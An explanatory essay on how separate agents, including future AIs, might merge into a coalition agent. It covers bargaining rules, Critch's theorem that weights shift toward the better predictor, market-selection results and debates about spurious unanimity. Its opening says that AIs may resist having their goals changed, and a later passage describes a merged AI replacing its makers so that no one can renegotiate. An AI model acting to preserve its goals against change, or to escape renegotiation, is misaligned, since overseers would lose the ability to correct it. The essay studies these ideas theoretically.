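Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks highly capable AIs might remain coalitions whose parts bargain with one another. In *Coalitional agency*, he contrasts this with an argument that AIs' goals will become more systematic as the AIs become more intelligent, until they care only about maximizing the amount of some simple pattern. He thinks AIs may try to prevent this change, since an agent that wants to achieve its present goals usually has a reason to preserve them.

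One objection is that such a coalition is unstable, because its parts could choose a leader at random and the coalition would become an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Ngo replies that a random leader is very far from Pareto optimal. In the chart used to prove Harsanyi's theorem, a random leader would give Alice and Bob an average of 5 each, while the compromise gives them 7 and 6. His reply works where good compromises exist, but Dai's example of paperclips and staples has none.

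Dai worries instead that agents with explicit utility functions may find it easier to merge, which would pressure other agents to simplify their goals before fully understanding them. Ngo hopes that agents will coordinate to reduce this pressure, since few would want their goals simplified.

Ngo presents coalitional agency as a rough sketch that does not specify how the parts combine their utilities, so we cannot infer from it whether the coalition would accept gamble A or gamble B.

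### Tiny chances of vast gains

When a merged agent adds up its members' utilities, a member with linear utility can make it stake everything on a tiny chance of a huge prize. One might hope bargaining would prevent this.

In Garrabrant's theory, the merged agent raises each member's expected utility to the power of that member's share of influence and multiplies the results. Like Nash's original rule, this rule doesn't depend on the units of utility, so a member can't take control just by having enormous numbers in its utility function.

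Bargaining afresh at every decision helps less than one might expect. Suppose again that the linear and the cautious member can stake their 100 units on a 1% chance of a prize, that they have equal influence, and that they would have nothing without a deal. If the merged agent maximizes the product of their expected utilities and cannot decide by coin toss, it takes the gamble for any prize above about 993,000, compared with 108,000 if it maximizes the sum.

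If the merged agent can decide at random whether to gamble, it will sometimes gamble once the prize exceeds about 20,000. The probability of gambling rises towards 50% as the prize grows and never goes much higher, so the linear member gets its way about half the time, in line with its share of the influence. The same limit applies if the chance of winning is one in a million.

But an agent that bargains afresh tosses a new coin for each offer. Over ten such offers, the probability that it stakes everything at least once is about 99.9%. If the members had bargained over all ten offers together, they could have kept that probability near 50%.

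A better disagreement point protects the cautious member more than the product does. If each member could keep 50 units by refusing to merge, the merged agent would have to leave the cautious member at least as well off, on average, as it would be with those 50 units. The agent's chance of taking the gamble would then stay below 4%, however large the prize. Over ten separate offers, its chance of taking at least one could still reach about a third.

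Garrabrant's theory allows another kind of protection. In his example, two thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The agent could be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour of work is up to five times as effective in some as in others. If the part that wants to play is a single member, the agent works full-time in the three kinds of world where work is most effective and plays full-time in the other two. If that part counts as five members, one for each kind of world, the agent spends some time on games in every kind. It works only 80% of the time even where work is most effective, because the member for that world gets nothing from games played in the others.

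If every member is split in this way, with one part for each possible state of the world, the merged agent maximizes the expected sum of the logarithms of its members' utilities instead of the product of their expected utilities. It would then refuse any gamble that might leave a member with nothing. It would also refuse gamble A, which both members want. The merged agent is therefore more cautious than any of its members, whereas its caution would stay within their range if each member were counted only once.

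In related work, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt ask whether a moral theory that someone considers very unlikely can still determine their decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. They describe a woman who is almost certain that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10 billion billion insects alive at any time, so if she maximises expected value she may devote nearly all her time and money to them.

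Under Nash's rule, high stakes alone would not have this effect. If there are two options and the disagreement point gives each theory the value of its worse option, the agent follows each theory with a probability equal to its credence in that theory, so a theory with a credence of 1% gets its way 1% of the time. This protection can fail if the disagreement point is terrible for the likely theory but, for the unlikely theory, hardly worse than that theory's worse option. The likely theory then gains so much from any deal that its bargaining position is weak. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the bargaining approach is somewhat more resistant to such takeovers than maximising expected value, but not immune.

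Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that the rule is cautious only about which theory is right. Suppose a donor is unsure whether to give to the poor or to animals, and each theory values money for its cause linearly. Under Nash's rule he should split the money, which many people feel drawn to do. But flipping a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause does equally well under the rule. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. Mainly for this reason and because of cases like Jenny's, they tentatively prefer at least one version of maximising expected value.

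Maximizing the product of expected utilities does not protect the merged agent from a gamble that all its members favor. If every member has linear utility and a fixed share of the total, each would stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance of multiplying the total by two million, and so would the merged agent.

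## What happens when members disagree about the odds?

The results so far assume that members agree on the probabilities, but rival AIs, companies or states may well disagree about how the world works. Critch proved in 2017 that when members disagree, a merged agent with fixed weights can't satisfy the ex ante Pareto rule. It must instead give more and more weight to the members whose beliefs better predict what it observes, and its attitude to risk changes as the weights change.

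### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell explain the result with a robot that Alice and Bob own together. The robot will receive a cake, and it can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, so both prefer a sure half to a coin flip for the whole cake, which is worth 15. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

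If they tell the robot to halve the cake, each gets 20. If they tell it to give everything to Alice when the cake is red and everything to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer the second policy, so under the ex ante Pareto rule the robot must not halve the cake. Both prefer that policy only if each is more than two-thirds sure of winning.

The members accept this gamble only because they disagree about the odds. If they agreed, whatever the odds, at least one of them would have no more than an even chance of winning and would prefer half the cake. Neither member has become more willing to take risks, and Alice would accept the same gamble on her own at the odds she believes in. But an observer who thought the two colours equally likely might conclude that the robot enjoys risk, since it gives up a sure 20 for each member for a gamble worth 15.

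No fixed weights can produce this policy. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. Halving the cake always scores 20, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Bob therefore gets the whole cake if r is below 1/3, Alice gets it if r is above 2/3, and they split it if r is between those values. The cake's colour could only break ties, which occur when r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3. Critch and Russell checked those cases and found that one member expects at most 20.

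A robot that bargained again after seeing the cake would do no better. Under Nash's rule, it would always split the cake in half, because 20 × 20 is more than 30 × 0.

### How the weights follow the evidence

The proof builds on the one for Harsanyi's theorem.

1. Describe each member's view as a separate decision problem. It contains the states the world could be in, the effects of the agent's actions, the observations the agent might make, the probabilities of all these, and the member's utility for each course of events. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The problems must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that one policy can run in all of them.
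2. Plot every policy on the same kind of chart as before, but measure each member's expected utility by its own beliefs. Every Pareto optimal policy again maximises w₁ times Alice's expectation plus w₂ times Bob's, for some weights that add up to 1.
3. Now imagine one combined problem that begins with a hidden coin toss. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and the agent's goal is hers. With probability w₂, the world works as Bob believes and the goal is his. A policy's expected utility in this mixture equals the weighted sum in step 2, so the Pareto optimal policies are the best policies for such mixtures.
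4. An agent in the mixture gradually learns how the hidden coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed for Alice is proportional to w₁ multiplied by the probability that she gave to everything the agent has observed.

At each step, the merged agent therefore chooses the action with the highest score, where

score = w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[u₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability of the agent's observations so far, given its actions, under Alice's original beliefs. E₁[u₁] is the utility she expects from the action after updating her beliefs on those observations. The other two terms are Bob's equivalents. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

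In the cake example, suppose the weights start equal. A red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she then has 90% of the total, well above the two thirds at which the robot gives her everything. The robot would make the same choices if Alice had started with any weight between about 18% and 82%, so hard bargaining over the starting weights would have made little difference.

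In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If the two start with equal weights, Alice will have 82% of the weight if the Horsemen appear and 11% if they don't. Given their own odds, Alice and Bob each expect to have 75% of the weight on average. Each can therefore expect the merged agent to share their own attitude to risk.

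The hidden coin is a mathematical device that no member needs to believe in. But it oddly ties facts to values, so that either Alice is right about both how the world works and which goals to pursue, or Bob is. Critch speculates that some people may be mixtures of this kind. When new evidence shifted their priorities, they might feel as if they had answered a moral question.

### Bolder members bet more

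Alice and Bob ignore small disagreements only because the robot can't cut the cake into other sizes. If it could cut anywhere, they would bet on any difference in their beliefs, and their risk aversion would determine the size of the bet. The following figures are an illustration for two members with equal starting weights and the same utility function:

| Members' utility | Winner's share if each was 60% sure | Winner's share if each was 90% sure |
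|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% |
| Square root | 69% | 99% |
| Logarithmic | 60% | 90% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 55% | 75% |

Members with linear utility bet everything they have, even when they disagree only slightly about the odds. Cautious members also bet, because almost anyone would accept a small enough bet at odds they consider favourable, but the loser keeps a substantial share.

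Two members can bet on a fact that neither of them otherwise cares about. Critch and Russell mention two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 and bet $100 on it, so that his birth year decides who pays. A merged agent whose members have linear utilities could likewise use a trivial fact to decide which member gets a galaxy.

### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a merged agent and ran it in FrozenLake, a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. One member wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery and would send the agent to a neighbouring square it had not chosen on a fifth of its moves.

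The researchers computed a policy for the mixture of these two problems and tried it in both worlds. In the world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first member's relative weight by 1.25 (1/0.8), so eight successes raised it about six-fold. By the ninth frame of the recording, the agent had turned towards goal 1. On the slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The first member had given a slip zero probability, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

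The researchers also examined whether the losing member would be tempted to end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path, using that member's beliefs. In the world without slips, the second member expected a good result until the agent turned, because it thought a slip was still likely and a single slip would have given it full control. When the agent turned, that member's expected reward fell sharply. On the slippery lake, the first member could tell immediately that it had lost.

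These were single runs in a very simple world, and the theorem already implied that the weights would shift. The experiment mainly shows that such a policy can work in practice, and also how much a member can lose by being certain. If the first member had assigned a 1% chance to slipping, one slip would have cut its relative weight to a twentieth of its previous value, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

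### Drifting towards the better predictor

Suppose a merged agent watches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One member correctly gives heads a 60% probability on every flip, and the other gives it 50%. Each head multiplies the first member's relative weight by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. In 100 flips with 60 heads, that weight grows about 7.5-fold. The less accurate member still has about an 18% chance of being ahead by luck after 100 flips. After 1,000 flips, that chance is below 0.1%, and the typical ratio of the first member's weight to the second's is more than 500 million to one.

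To see the effect on risk, let one member have linear utility and the other square-root utility, with the Nash weights from their earlier bargain. Their merged agent would stake everything on doubling its resources if the chance of success was above 59%. Suppose they agree about the odds of that gamble, disagree only about the coin, and keep their shares of the resources. The chance of success that the merged agent requires then changes as follows:

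| Flips | Typical weight ratio | Required chance if the bold member is right about the coin | Required chance if the cautious member is right about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 54% | 64% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 52% | 67% |
| 200 | 56 | 50% | 70% |

The merged agent's attitude to this gamble stays within the range of its members' attitudes, 50% to 71%, but ends up at one end or the other. Which end it reaches depends entirely on who predicts coins better, and that has no obvious connection with how much risk anyone should take.

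The ratio grows this quickly because the second member never learns. If it had started by treating every possible bias as equally likely and updated after each flip, it would typically be about eight-fold behind after 100 flips, slightly worse than if it had stayed at 50%. But after 1,000 flips it would be only 26-fold behind, instead of 500 million-fold. Merging with a member that learns would therefore lead to much slower drift, though the member that was right from the start would still pull ahead.

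### Accuracy and patience in markets

Economists had already found a similar drift among traders. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders who choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper most, and the market eventually drives out the others.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto optimal way of dividing resources over time. Only patience and beliefs determine whether a trader survives or its consumption shrinks to zero. The result is relevant to merged agents because it holds whether the division comes from a market or a contract.

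Blume and Easley's later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), works through a simple case with equally patient traders who have logarithmic utility. After each event, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that event. The weights in Critch's theorem change in exactly the same way. The market price of a claim that pays out if an event happens is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Blume and Easley call the market "a Bayesian learner" because its prices change in the same way as the forecasts of someone who is unsure which trader is right.

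Patience can make up for poor predictions. In the survey, each trader has a survival index, which is the logarithm of its discount factor minus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. The discount factor measures how much the trader values consumption next period compared with now. The penalty is the relative entropy, the average rate at which the trader's weight falls behind that of someone who knows the true probabilities. Traders whose index is below the highest vanish.

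A member that gives the biased coin a 50% chance of heads incurs a penalty of about 0.02 per flip. If its discount factor is 0.99, it will still outlast a member with perfect predictions and a discount factor of 0.96. The merged agent would then take on the risk attitude of the more patient but less accurate member.

A merged agent that ignored differences in patience could behave very badly. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a person who adds up the values of work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by a tenth. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.2. But if the person redoes the calculation every morning with the same weights, they play forever,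 which is worth only 1. They would keep to the plan if the weight of play relative to work fell each day to five ninths of its previous level.

### Does survival favour the bold?

In the markets that Blume and Easley describe, attitudes to risk do not affect survival. Bradford DeLong and colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher average returns than traders with accurate beliefs because they take more risk. But a high average return does not guarantee survival, so this result is no reason to expect a merged agent to drift towards its boldest member.

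The result depends on total resources staying within fixed limits. If they grow quickly enough, less risk-averse traders can win even with worse predictions. Suppose a bold member with logarithmic utility gives the biased coin 50%, and a cautious member with a relative risk aversion of 2 gives it the correct 60%. If they are equally patient, the cautious member ends up with nearly everything when resources stay constant, but the bold member does when resources grow by more than about 2% per flip. Shrinking resources favour the cautious member.

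This fits the finding of Hara and colleagues that the boldest members of a coalition take a growing share as it gets richer. Blume and Easley warn against interpreting this growth as a reward for taking risks, since it would also happen in a world without uncertainty. A member whose utility curve bends less is more willing to wait and consume when resources are plentiful. Either way, the decisions of a quickly expanding singleton could become more like those of its boldest member, even if that member was a poor forecaster.

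Selection can also fail in incomplete markets, where traders can't buy claims on every possible outcome. Overoptimistic traders may bid up the price of an asset so far that accurate traders choose to consume more and save less, until they have almost nothing left. This should be less of a problem for merged agents, because their members can write into the policy any bet whose result the agent will observe.

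Some disagreements are still very hard to bet on. According to *New paper*, a 2017 announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Critch worked, AI developers disagree widely about how hard it is to align AI with human goals. MIRI hoped that formal ways of resolving such disagreements would make cooperation more attractive than racing. But if a developer predicts a catastrophe and is right, there may be nothing left to reward it with. The other developers would have to compensate it in advance or offer it a larger share of the gains if all goes well.

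Even when selection works, it can waste information. Suppose one member gives the biased coin a 50% chance of heads and another gives it 70%. Their average is exactly right, but in the long run only the first member survives, because it loses slightly less from its error. As *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out, a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the accuracy it could have gained by balancing opposite biases. Members who trusted their average could adopt it before merging, and they would then have no disagreement about the odds to bet on.

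### Do members know what they disagree about?

Critch considers one of his assumptions critical. The members must know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account.

Suppose instead that Bob is confident of a green cake because he has secretly seen the baker's order. If Alice knew this, she would adopt his probabilities. She would then expect only 3 from the bet and would insist on half the cake. Bob expects 27 from the bet and 20 from half the cake, so he has a good reason to keep quiet. Alice should be suspicious of anyone so eager to bet with her.

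Critch suggests that members could trade information for influence. Alice might accept a lower weight if Bob shares what he knows, because better information would help her choose a better policy. Critch leaves open how they would carry out such a trade. Bob would have to reveal enough to show that his information was valuable without giving it away.

Members may also misreport their beliefs. Suppose the weights start out equal, Bob honestly reports that he is 90% sure the cake will be green, and Alice is really only 60% sure it will be red. If she reports this honestly, the robot gives her all of a red cake and none of a green one, for an expected utility of 18. If she instead claims to think the colours equally likely, she still gets all of a red cake, but the robot splits a green one equally between them. Her expected utility rises to 26, while Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

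Bob could refuse to merge on those terms if he knew what she really believed. AIs that can read each other's code might be able to check this, but they would have to find out what the other AI predicts as well as what it wants.

The merged agent would have to judge Alice's prospects by her beliefs and Bob's by his, even if it could predict the cake's colour better than either of them. Pitis considers the bargain socially suboptimal in such cases and recommends trying to unify the members' beliefs instead.

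### Can the loser reopen the deal?

Critch and Russell note that such a contract could make negotiations more successful, provided the members are still willing to uphold it after it has settled their bets. Bob accepted a 10% chance of getting no cake, but once the robot sees a red cake, he would like to renegotiate. If both members expected the loser to succeed, the bet would be worthless from the start, because they would always end up with half each.

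The merged agent has no reason to reopen the deal, because the policy it follows is the best one for the mixture and remains so at every later step. But members that still exist outside the merged agent and have some power of their own might try to reopen the deal. Critch and Russell leave that case to future work.

Suppose the two square-root AIs that each valued war as much as a sure 22.5% of all resources merge with equal weights. One is right about the biased coin, and the other thinks the coin is fair. The less accurate AI typically gets about 17% of the resources if the merged agent divides them after 40 flips, and less than 2% after 100 flips. It would prefer war to either share if it could still fight on even terms. But it might not rebel before the division, because it would expect its luck to improve, like the second member in the frozen lake example.

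The members could prevent this by agreeing to guarantee each member a minimum share worth at least as much to that member as leaving. They would then have to make smaller bets, and each would expect to gain less from the merger. But the less accurate member would keep some influence, so the merged agent would not fully take on the other member's attitude to risk.

Before the first bet is settled, the members could also make it impossible to leave. In AI 2027, for example, the jointly designed AI gradually replaces the two AIs that built it. Once they were gone, nobody could renegotiate the deal, and the merged agent's attitude to risk could drift until it matched the better predictor's.

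## Should a merged agent take bets that its members accept for opposite reasons?

Under Critch's rule, the merged agent's weights shift. Members who don't want this might prefer an agent with one set of probabilities and one fixed utility function. Such an agent can't respect every unanimous preference they have, so they must decide which ones it may overrule.

### One agent, two planets

Suppose a merged agent has two planets to give away. The first is worth 10 units of utility to Alice and 1 to Bob. The second is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. The agent weights their utilities equally. Alice is 70% sure that a comet will return, and Bob is 70% sure that it won't.

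For each planet the agent can offer a bet, in which Alice gets the planet if the comet returns and Bob gets it if not, or the same bet with the winners swapped. Both members prefer the unswapped bet for both planets, because it gives each of them what looks like a 70% chance instead of a 30% chance. The merged agent has a single probability for the comet's return, and this leads to a contradiction (the numbers are an illustration):

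- The first planet is worth more in Alice's hands, so the agent agrees with its members only if it thinks the comet will probably return.
- The second planet is worth more in Bob's hands, so the agent agrees with its members only if it thinks the comet probably won't return.

The agent could avoid this problem by giving Alice more than ten times Bob's weight. It would then prefer that Alice, rather than Bob, have each planet, and it could also adopt her view of the comet. But if a third planet were worth 1 to Alice and 1,000 to Bob, even that ratio would be too low. With a rich enough range of outcomes, the agent can avoid the problem only by giving Bob no weight.

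Mongin proved a general version in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (1995), after Hylland and Zeckhauser found a similar impossibility in 1979. He assumed that the members and the merged agent all satisfy the axioms of Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility theory to agents that form their own probabilities. If the merged agent must follow every unanimous strict preference, it has to take its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. If it must also choose any option that one member prefers and none opposes, no such agent exists unless the members share their probabilities or their utilities. A few technical exceptions can arise when one member's probabilities are a mixture of the others'.

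### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Economists could respond by giving up either the single set of probabilities or the ex ante Pareto rule. Mongin (2015) argued that the Pareto rule was at fault in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. He called an agreement spurious if people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. The impossibility proof needs the rule to cover at least one spurious agreement and one genuine one, so the proof fails if the rule covers only genuine agreements.

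Mongin's example is a poor country with old traditions, where an international organisation could pay for a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of the people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect it to leave that way of life intact and make things slightly more convenient. Mongin thinks their unanimous support gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge, since it would have to base its decision on the people's reasons, and these contradict each other. He doesn't conclude that the organisation should refuse.

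Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, which means death. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, which is more than the 83% or so he needs to prefer fighting. Under the ex ante Pareto rule, a merged agent acting for both must prefer the duel because both men do. Yet whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4, so an agent that weights them equally and uses any single probability would reject the duel.

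Mongin also objects to unanimity when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want only to end the traditional way of life, sentimentalists want only to help the poor, and each group accepts the effect it dislikes to get the one it wants. Mongin thinks their agreement carries no weight.

This goes too far for a merger of value systems, which depends on agreements that members reach for different reasons. Jenny's compromise between utilitarianism and common-sense morality was valuable because it was good according to each theory for a different reason. Mongin's argument is much stronger when the members disagree about facts, because then at least one of them is wrong.

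### Averaging the members' beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto rule only to options where all members agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that the merged agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities a weighted average of their probabilities.

A rule about shared beliefs also determines how the merged agent must combine conflicting ones. The proof starts from an event to which every member gives a probability of 50%. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. The merged agent must therefore be indifferent too, so it also gives the event 50%. Savage's axioms guarantee many such events, and the proof shows that only a weighted average of the members' probabilities matches the agreed 50% on all of them.

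An agent of this kind calls off the duel if it gives the two men's beliefs and utilities equal weight. It also separates facts from values, which Critch's agent can't do. New evidence moves its averaged beliefs towards those of the member that predicts better, but doesn't change the weights on the utilities. The agent formed from the bold and the cautious member would keep its 59% threshold for a double-or-nothing gamble whichever member was right about the biased coin.

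But averaging can make a merged agent bolder or more cautious than all its members, even about indivisible gambles. Suppose the two members also disagree about the chance of success. The bold member needs a chance above 50% and estimates 49%, and the cautious member needs about 70.7% and estimates 70%, so both refuse. The average of their estimates is 59.5%, just above the merged agent's threshold of 58.6%, so the merged agent accepts.

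Conversely, the merged agent can refuse a bet that both members want to take. The weights that lead to an equal split of resources raise its threshold to 62%. If the members estimate 51% and 71%, both want to go ahead, but the average is 61%, so the merged agent refuses. When members had the same beliefs, the ex ante Pareto rule excluded both results.

The decision analyst Howard Raiffa described a similar conflict in 1968. A panel of experts may all prefer one option, even though another comes out ahead when their utilities and probabilities are averaged separately. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer. That is reasonable for someone who hires experts to get the best estimate of each quantity, but less convincing to members who own the resources and have all rejected the option that the averages support.

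### Which average, and of what?

A merged agent that averages its members' beliefs once and then updates that average on new evidence can reach a different answer from one that lets each member update and then averages again. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a new technology is safe, Bob is 10% sure, and a test gives a result that is nine times as likely if the technology is safe as if it isn't. Updating the initial average of 50% gives 90%. Updating separately takes Alice to 98.8% and Bob to 50%, which average to about 74%. If the agent must be at least 80% sure to use the technology, it might plan to use it after a good result because it expects to be 90% sure, then abandon the plan when the result arrives and the new average is 74%.

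*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows how to avoid this. It requires a group to maximise expected utility at every moment and to update by Bayes' rule. Given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, the group must add up its members' utilities and combine their probabilities geometrically. If it has two equal members, it multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the example, the group is at 50% before the test and 90% after it, whichever order it follows.

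The geometric method favours whoever is more certain, which could be dangerous when the agent faces a risk of ruin. If Alice thinks an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything and Bob thinks the chance is 99%, an ordinary average gives 49.5% and a geometric one gives about 1%. If Alice thought the chance was zero, the merged agent would too, whatever Bob believed. An overconfident pessimist could likewise stop a safe experiment.

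Neither method works well if members know different things. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Each is then asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. If 5% of the balls are white, someone who drew a white ball will give this a 5% chance, because it is true only if the other person also drew white. If both say 5%, either average is also 5%. But an observer who understands the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

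*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the restricted Pareto rule. The rule can force a group to follow a shared preference that all its members would drop if they pooled their private information. Anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the rule also knows enough to pool that information.

In Mongin's example, the problem disappears if the two people tell each other their estimates, because each can then work out what the other saw. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities can't knowingly disagree after receiving different information. AIs that can share evidence should therefore do so before they average anything. If they still disagree, either they started from different assumptions or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

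The merged agent could also ignore its members' beliefs and use its own. Some welfare economists, whom Mongin calls the ex post school, derive a society's utility function from its members' but don't derive its probabilities from theirs. Pitis likewise thinks it can be justified for an agent acting for several members to judge each member's prospects by its own probabilities. This makes most sense if the merged agent knows far more than its members did. But Mongin complains that the ex post school doesn't explain where the probabilities should come from. Members that expect to disagree with the merged agent would also have to trust whoever designs how it learns.

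### Sharing risks without placing bets

The economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, try to overrule as few unanimous preferences as possible. Their rule requires that everyone affected by a change prefer it given their own beliefs, and that there be at least one belief that, if they all shared it, would still lead them all to prefer the change.

Suppose Ann and Bill have a dollar each and are risk-neutral. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the price of oil will be above $100 in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with $1.33. The equations would be the same if they were swapping an apple for a banana. But unlike a difference in taste, their disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong, because the probability can't be both two thirds and one third. They have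 only $2 between them, so no shared belief would let both expect more than a dollar, and the bet fails the test.

The following start-up deal passes the test. Agnes has an idea that will either make $10 million or lose the initial $1 million. She is 90% sure it will succeed but can't bear the risk. Barry gives it only a 30% chance of success, but he is risk-neutral, so he puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement about the odds, because both would also want it if Barry were as confident as Agnes.

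If no member is risk-seeking and all start with sure amounts of a single resource, a bet between them provably can never pass. If they all held the same belief, each would need a higher average amount to agree to the bet, and the average amounts can't all rise when the total stays the same. In simple cases with two people and a fixed total, the rule supports trades that move them closer to full insurance and rejects trades that move them further from it.

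Members of a coalition can therefore still share a risky project, and they give up only the extra risk they would create by betting against one another. The merged agent can test a trade using only their utilities and consent, without knowing what they really believe, so members have less to gain from misreporting their probabilities.

The rule doesn't cover cases where the members are not unanimous, so the merged agent still needs a way to rank the remaining options. Averaging the members' beliefs is one way, but it can violate even this weaker rule. The bold and the cautious member both refuse the doubling gamble, and would still refuse it if they shared the bold member's estimate of 49%, yet the agent that averages their beliefs accepts it.

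There is also a loophole, which the paper acknowledges, because the shared belief can be one that no member finds remotely plausible. Suppose two people want to bet, and somebody adds a state of the world in which the bet brings both of them eternal bliss. Both consider this state impossible, but the bet now passes because both would want it if they thought bliss was likely.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, rule out such bets with a stricter test: every member must prefer the change under every member's beliefs. The bet with eternal bliss fails, while the start-up passes at both 90% and 30%. An agent that adds up utilities and averages beliefs, with no negative weights, always satisfies this test. However, under this test the agent may overrule its members more often, as it does when both refuse the doubling gamble.

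### Would members accept an agent that refuses to bet?

Mongin writes about an observer who judges on behalf of a society. A merged agent is in a weaker position, because it exists only if its members agree to create it. Ann and Bill each expect a third more from an agent that lets them bet than from one that doesn't. If the agent's designer explains that one of them must be wrong, each can reply that the other is wrong. Averaging their probabilities to one half doesn't help, since both think that figure is inaccurate. They could also bet before they merge, and a ban would then affect only questions that arise later.

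This is a strong argument about any single bet, but the gains exist only in the members' expectations. Ann and Bill believe the bet is worth $2.67 to them in total, but they will have $2 afterwards whatever happens to the price of oil.

They could easily end up with less. Each would pay up to 33 cents to be allowed to bet, so a bookmaker could charge them almost a third of everything they own and make a guaranteed profit. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this danger arises whenever members can transfer a single resource, are not risk-seeking, and all accept a trade that no shared belief could justify. An outsider who knows their utilities, even without knowing their exact beliefs, can then design a bet that some of them will accept from any position of full insurance, and can take a fee each time. A merged agent that followed the full ex ante Pareto rule would have to approve such deals whenever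 its members had no better option, even though the total is certain to shrink.

Members might also view these bets differently if they chose a rule before knowing what they would disagree about. Suppose Ann expects many disagreements with Bill and thinks each of them will be right about equally often. She then expects to break even by betting at even odds. If she is averse to risk, or there are fees, she expects betting to leave her worse off and should prefer an agent that refuses. She has no such reason if she considers herself the better forecaster. A ban on betting is therefore most likely to appeal to cautious members with similar track records, while bold members who trust their own judgement will probably insist on the right to bet.

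Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restrictions strongest when institutions manage other people's money. They suggest that a regulator could require a pension fund and a bank to show a single belief under which neither loses from a trade. AIs that negotiate for a company or a country would also be staking other people's resources, and those people may not share the AIs' confidence. They could ask for the same check on the merged agent, which would be easy to run once someone had specified the utilities and the possible states of the world.

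## What if expected utility fails for the members or the whole?

Most of the results so far assume that members maximise expected utility, and Harsanyi's theorem assumes the same of the merged agent. Some philosophers now think a rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility, and trained AIs may not do so anyway.

### Caution outside the utility function

An expected utility maximiser can be cautious about a quantity only if it values extra units less as it gets more of them. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a case where this seems too strict. A patient values each remaining year of life equally. One treatment is certain to shorten her life by two years. Another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. If her utility is proportional to years of life, expected utility theory requires her to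 choose the second treatment, but the first also looks like a reasonable choice.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in 2013 that permits both choices, building on work by the economist John Quiggin. In her theory, each agent has a risk function r as well as utilities and probabilities. To value a gamble, number its outcomes from worst to best, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting outcome k or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is then

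u(o₁) + r(P₂) × [u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 90% chance of an improvement counts as only 81%, so the agent is cautious.

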